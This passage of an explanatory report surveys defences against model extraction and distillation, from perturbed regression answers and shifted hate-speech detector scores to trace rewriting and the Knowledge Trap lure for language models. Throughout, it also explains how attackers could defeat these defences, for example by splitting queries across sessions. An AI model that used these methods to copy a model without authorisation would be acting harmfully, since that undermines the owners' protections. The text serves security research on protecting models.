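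The nearest-neighbour result from Wang and colleagues is a version of the ceiling for curves of unknown shape: it caps the copy's squared error at a constant multiple of the utility loss U. One way to see why is to suppose the attacker answers each new question with the service's reply to the closest query. The error in that reply is the perturbation, whose average square is U, plus the change in the true function between the two inputs, which vanishes as the queries fill the space. The argument also holds for correlated noise because it doesn't rely on averaging.

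Both versions assume that the attacker learns the service's answers at the inputs where the copy will be used. A defence can exceed the ceiling if the attacker's fitting method doesn't learn those answers.

### Order Disguise

Wang and colleagues built such a defence, Order Disguise, for an attacker who fits polynomials and lets the data choose the degree. This attacker tries a straight line, a quadratic, a cubic and so on, and scores each with an information criterion, which rewards a close fit and charges for every extra power of x. The service receives the whole batch of queries at once and picks a target degree k above the true one. It then

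1. computes xᵏ for every query;
2. finds the part of xᵏ that the lower powers can't reproduce on those queries;
3. scales these two lists of numbers to the same length and adds them together;
4. scales the sum so that its average square equals the budget U, and adds it to the true answers.

The second list makes the attacker choose degree k, because no lower-degree curve fits it. The first list makes the chosen curve very wrong at inputs that the batch happened to miss. Holding back some of the served answers to check the fit wouldn't warn the attacker, because all of them lie exactly on the wrong curve, which is a polynomial of degree k.

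High powers are dangerous because rare inputs dominate their averages. If x is standard normal, x¹² averages 10,395, and 77% of that comes from inputs more than 3 away from zero. Such inputs occur about once in 370 draws, so about three in four batches of 100 queries contain none. In those batches, a perturbation proportional to x⁶ that meets the budget on the queries exceeds it more than fourfold when averaged over fresh inputs. The copy can end up worse than the service because the customers' loss is measured on the queries and the copy's error on fresh inputs.

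Wang and colleagues prove that the copy's squared error is at least of order k^γ·U, where γ is a positive constant that depends on the inputs, not Grana's garbling strength. The proof requires that extreme inputs be rare enough for a batch to miss them, and that the budget be large enough to outweigh the criterion's penalty for extra powers. For normally distributed inputs, γ is 2 and the target degree can be 4 ln n, so the error is at least of order (ln n)²·U. This attacker's copy therefore gets worse with more queries. Going from 100 queries to 10,000 quadruples the multiple of U.

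Wang and colleagues included Order Disguise in the simulation described earlier, which used a quadratic function and a utility loss of 0.25. The inputs lay between 0 and 1, mostly near 0, and the attacker considered polynomial degrees up to the cube root of the number of queries (just under 8 for 500 queries). Over 100 runs per setting, each with 1,000 fresh test inputs, Order Disguise was the only defence that kept the error of the attacker's copy above the utility loss. The results hardly changed when the attacker used either of two other selection criteria.

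The attacker in this simulation treats the answers as correct. Switching to nearest neighbours undoes most of the protection, bringing the error back to the order of U. An attacker who knows the algorithm can do much better, by a calculation that is not in the paper. The attacker uses k + 1 queries to fit the degree-k polynomial exactly. The true function has a lower degree, so the coefficient of xᵏ comes entirely from the perturbation. The budget, which sets the perturbation's size, is the only secret in Order Disguise. Everything else about the perturbation depends on the queries, which the attacker chose, so the attacker can calculate its size from that coefficient. Subtracting the perturbation leaves the true function.

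The algorithm also needs more than k queries at once to calculate the perturbation, so it cannot calculate it when an attacker sends queries one at a time and waits for each answer.

### Misleading the choice of inputs

Wang and colleagues' second tailored defence, Misleading Variable Projection, targets attackers who use LASSO. LASSO is a form of least squares that penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights and so sets many of them to exactly zero. It suits models with nearly as many inputs as the attacker has queries, because it selects inputs as well as estimating their weights.

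The service chooses a subset of the inputs and finds the linear function of them that best fits the true answers on the batch. It then moves the answers towards that function as far as the budget allows. If the answers reach it before the budget runs out, the service uses the rest to scale up all the answers by a common factor, which is Grana's stretch applied to the output.

Wang and colleagues describe the defence as leading the attacker to pick inputs that the model doesn't use. But their printed algorithm samples the subset from the inputs with non-zero weights, so the attacker would drop inputs that matter instead of adding ones that don't.

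One simulation used a linear model with 40 inputs, of which the first 15 had a weight of 3 and the rest had no effect. The attacker had 50 queries. Over 20 runs, with 400 test points, the defence gave the copy a larger error than independent noise, correlated noise or a constant did. It also caused the most mistakes in choosing inputs, counting both those wrongly included and those wrongly left out. Six other simulated models gave similar results.

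An attacker who chooses the wrong inputs can still predict accurately. In this test the 15 useful inputs came in three groups of five near-duplicates. An attacker who kept one input from a group and gave it the combined weight of all five would lose under 1% of that group's contribution to the variance of the answers. The mistake matters much less to a firm that wants to imitate the model than to one that wants to know which inputs drive it.

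Sending queries one at a time also works here. The subset can match any single answer exactly, so the algorithm uses its whole budget to move the answer a fixed amount away from zero. The attacker can cancel that amount by subtracting positive answers from one another, and the differences reveal every weight.

### Why neural networks need a different measure

D makes sense for a regression because normally only one set of weights gives the right answers. A neural network has many such sets. Swapping hidden units within a layer doesn't change the output, so a layer of ten units has 3,628,800 equivalent arrangements. If the units pass on positive signals and block negative ones, the owner could also double the weights into a unit and halve the weights out of it without changing any output.

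An attacker who trained a perfect copy from a random starting point would almost certainly end up with different weights from the owner's. The gap would look like a large estimation error, even though the theft had fully succeeded. Training again from another starting point would produce a different gap, so the estimate needn't settle on any value as queries accumulate.

Researchers therefore usually report clone accuracy, the share of test examples that the copy classifies correctly. Some report the copy's agreement with the original instead. *DistillGuard* (2026), an evaluation of defences for language models, calls distillation arguably the more practical threat because it requires no knowledge of the target's architecture and works with standard fine-tuning tools.

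An owner learns less about the long run from clone accuracy than from D, which is a limit that holds for any number of queries. Clone accuracy describes only one copy, trained in one way on one set of answers. It may be low because the answers lack the necessary information, or only because this attacker used them badly.

### The adversary-benignity curve

Xian and colleagues propose plotting the adversary's utility against the server's. The server's utility, on the horizontal axis, is for a classifier the share of queries that get the undefended model's label. The adversary's utility, on the vertical axis, is the share of test inputs on which the copy gives that label. Each pairing of an attack with a defence is one point, and a set of points forms an adversary-benignity curve. On the 45-degree line, the copy is as good as the service. The owner wants points below the line, where the service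 is better.

The paper's main theoretical result places the coin-flip region described earlier exactly on the line, because the attacker's and the customers' average errors are equal there. The two sine-wave examples fall on either side of the line, at (86%, 92%) and (98%, 90%).

Xian and colleagues prove that if the service flips each label with a probability below one half, an attacker who minimises errors on the service's answers recovers the model exactly. If the service flipped 45% of its labels, its answers would be right only 55% of the time, but the copy would always be right. If the probability is above one half for every input, the copy is always wrong, but an attacker who suspected this could reverse every label and have a perfect model.

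With labels, the copy can do worse than the service, which can't happen with squared error. An attacker who learns the service's most common label at each input makes errors only where the service is wrong at least half the time, so the copy's error rate is at most twice the service's. The copy in the example at (98%, 90%) exceeded this limit because its attacker fitted a straight boundary to lopsided queries and did not learn the most common label at every input.

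Xian and colleagues also plotted the published results for the boundary layer, which randomises labels near the decision boundary. With 1,000 queries, the service was right about 90% of the time and the copy about 62%. As the attacker's queries rose to 20,000, both figures moved towards 80%. Xian and colleagues conclude that the data match their theory. But the layer flips slightly fewer than half of the labels in its zone, so their own result on uneven coins implies that a copy trained on enough distinct queries would become more accurate than the service.

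Attackers can also get above the line by choosing their queries well. Xian and colleagues optimised 100 queries against a small neural network that distinguished handwritten 2s from 8s, and almost all of the resulting points lay above the line. A test on pictures of clothing showed the same pattern.

### Shifting a hate-speech detector

Wang and colleagues tried several defences on a detector that gives the probability that a comment is toxic. The owner built it from a pretrained language model and 159,566 labelled sentences from Wikipedia discussions. The attacker used an existing language model to convert each comment into a list of numbers, then trained a small network on these lists and the detector's answers for 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 comments. The attacker's comments came either from the same collection as the owner's or from a different one.

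Without a defence, the detector was cheap to steal. At one cent per query and one cent per human label, the owner's training data cost over $1,000, while an attacker could reach 90% of the detector's performance for about $10 with comments from the same collection, or about $50 with comments from the other collection. Neither randomly shuffling some of the probabilities nor Reverse Sigmoid made much difference. Adaptive Misinformation had a limited effect, especially when the attacker had many comments or comments similar to the owner's.

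Only their own defence, Misleading Shift, worked. The service finds the class it predicts most often in the batch, adds a constant δ to the logarithm of that class's probability in every answer, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With two classes, this moves every comment's log-odds by δ in the same direction. If most comments are classified as normal and δ = 2, the service reports an 80% probability that a comment is toxic as 35%, and a 95% probability as 72%.

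The copy learned to classify almost every comment as normal. Its F1 score, which combines the share of toxic comments it finds with the share of its warnings that are right, fell close to zero. Customers whose comments are mostly normal face the same shift, so the service misses toxic comments for them too. Wang and colleagues report that Misleading Shift hurt the copy's performance at every level of utility loss they tried.

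A constant shift leaves the order of the comments unchanged, so the copy still ranks a threat above a mild insult. An attacker with a few hand-labelled comments could therefore lower the cut-off from 50% until it separates the toxic comments from the normal ones. An attacker who knows the rule doesn't need labels, because they can send the same comment twice, once in a batch of mostly normal comments and once in a batch of mostly toxic ones. The shift is −δ in the first batch and +δ in the second, so averaging the two log-odds gives the undefended answer.

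### Poisoning the copy's training

For larger networks, several defences try to disrupt the attacker's training directly. A network learns from each example by computing a gradient, the direction in which to adjust its weights. Prediction Poisoning (2019) alters the returned probabilities within a set distance so that their gradient points as far as possible from the one the true probabilities would have produced. Gradient redirection, from *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022), pushes the gradient in a direction the owner chooses, and it alters the gradient more for the same change to the probabilities. In a variant described by Zhao and colleagues, the service multiplies its probabilities by a noise transition matrix, whose entries are set by an optimisation that includes the attacker's training as an inner problem.

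*MISLEADER* replaces the model instead of altering its answers one by one. The owner trains a substitute network d to minimise

(gap between d and the original on the owner's data) − λ × (gap between d and a simulated copy),

where λ is now a weight on protection, not a noise scale. The simulated copy trains on the substitute's answers to cropped, distorted and recoloured versions of the owner's images, which stand in for the attacker's queries. Training alternates between the two networks. The simulated attacker takes several steps towards the substitute, and the substitute then takes one step that keeps it close to the original and away from the copy.

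The owner does this for three networks with different architectures and serves the average of their probabilities. The owner mixes architectures because a copy does best when it has the same architecture as the network behind the service, and no single architecture matches all three.

The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of clones with the ResNet18 architecture. In both attacks, the attacker has no real images and must generate queries, up to 20 million for the ten-class task and 200 million for the hundred-class task.

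| Photographs | What the service returns | No defence | Prediction Poisoning | Gradient redirection | *MISLEADER* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes | All probabilities | 87.4 | 78.1 | 79.3 | 40.7 |
| 10 classes | Top class only | 84.7 | 84.1 | 84.3 | 71.0 |
| 100 classes | All probabilities | 58.7 | 38.7 | 39.1 | 15.3 |
| 100 classes | Top class only | 72.6 | 71.8 | 71.9 | 55.8 |

The two older defences hardly affect an attacker who trains on top classes alone. An attacker facing *MISLEADER* can also discard the probabilities, which limits the fall in clone accuracy to about 16 points on ten classes (from 87.4%, the best undefended figure, to 71.0%) and about 17 on a hundred. Those falls are still substantial, and the service's own accuracy rose from 94.9% to 95.5% on ten classes and from 76.7% to 78.2% on a hundred, because averaging several networks tends to improve predictions.

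Those service figures also suggest that the protection isn't permanent. The substitute is a fixed function that is right on about 95% of customers' images in the ten-class task, so a clone trained on its answers to realistic images should be about as accurate. This is hard to achieve in practice. When the attacker queried with images resembling the owner's data, clone accuracy on ten classes was 54.9%, compared with 85.4% without a defence. The paper leaves attackers who adapt to the defence to future work.

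### Language models

Defences that alter a language model's outputs are rare. *JudgeStealer* (2026) explains that most services return only free text, without token probabilities, so the owner has little room to change an answer without making it worse.

Where a service does return scores, *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) proposes passing them through a learned matrix first. The owner trains the matrix to reduce the information the scores carry about the query beyond what the correct answer already gives. That extra information, such as which wrong answers were nearly right, makes scores more useful than answers for training a copy. In the reported experiments, distillation was significantly less effective and the service stayed accurate on its tasks.

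Another approach keeps the final answer correct but alters the reasoning. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) compare several ways of rewriting a model's reasoning so that it stays coherent but teaches a student model less. Simply instructing a language model to do the rewriting had a strong effect, and the service's accuracy stayed the same or improved. The rewriting can also plant a statistical signature that shows up in any model trained on the text, which helps to prove theft. An attacker could presumably still train on the questions and correct final answers alone.

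Knowledge Trap, the defence in *Let Them Steal*, wastes the attacker's queries without making any answer less accurate. The owner builds a graph of 1,500 topics for each field, with information that is factually correct but useless for the tasks customers care about. For a medical service, one such topic is the medieval theory of bodily humours. The service scores each query for signs of extraction, including its length, words such as "define" and "explain", and how long the session has lasted. Once the score passes a threshold, the service ends each reply with a sentence that mentions one of the useless topics. An automated attacker that picks its next question from the last reply then asks about that topic, and each topic leads to three more.

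The tests used GPT-4.1 as the target and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the copy. After 500 queries, the copy's agreement with the target averaged 37.8% over five medical, financial and legal benchmarks with the defence and 44.0% without it. The detector flagged none of 8,242 ordinary queries. In the medical tests, the defence made the copy 11.3 points worse at 1,000 queries but only 8.1 points worse at 2,000, because a larger budget partly exhausts the graph.

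The effect depends on the attacker using earlier replies to choose later queries. The reduction was close to zero against attackers who fixed their queries in advance or imitated ordinary customers. Splitting the 500 queries over 20 sessions shrank the reduction from 8.2 points to 1.1, with a standard deviation of 1.4 across runs. Splitting queries takes no technical skill, and the distillation campaigns against Claude already spread theirs over many accounts.
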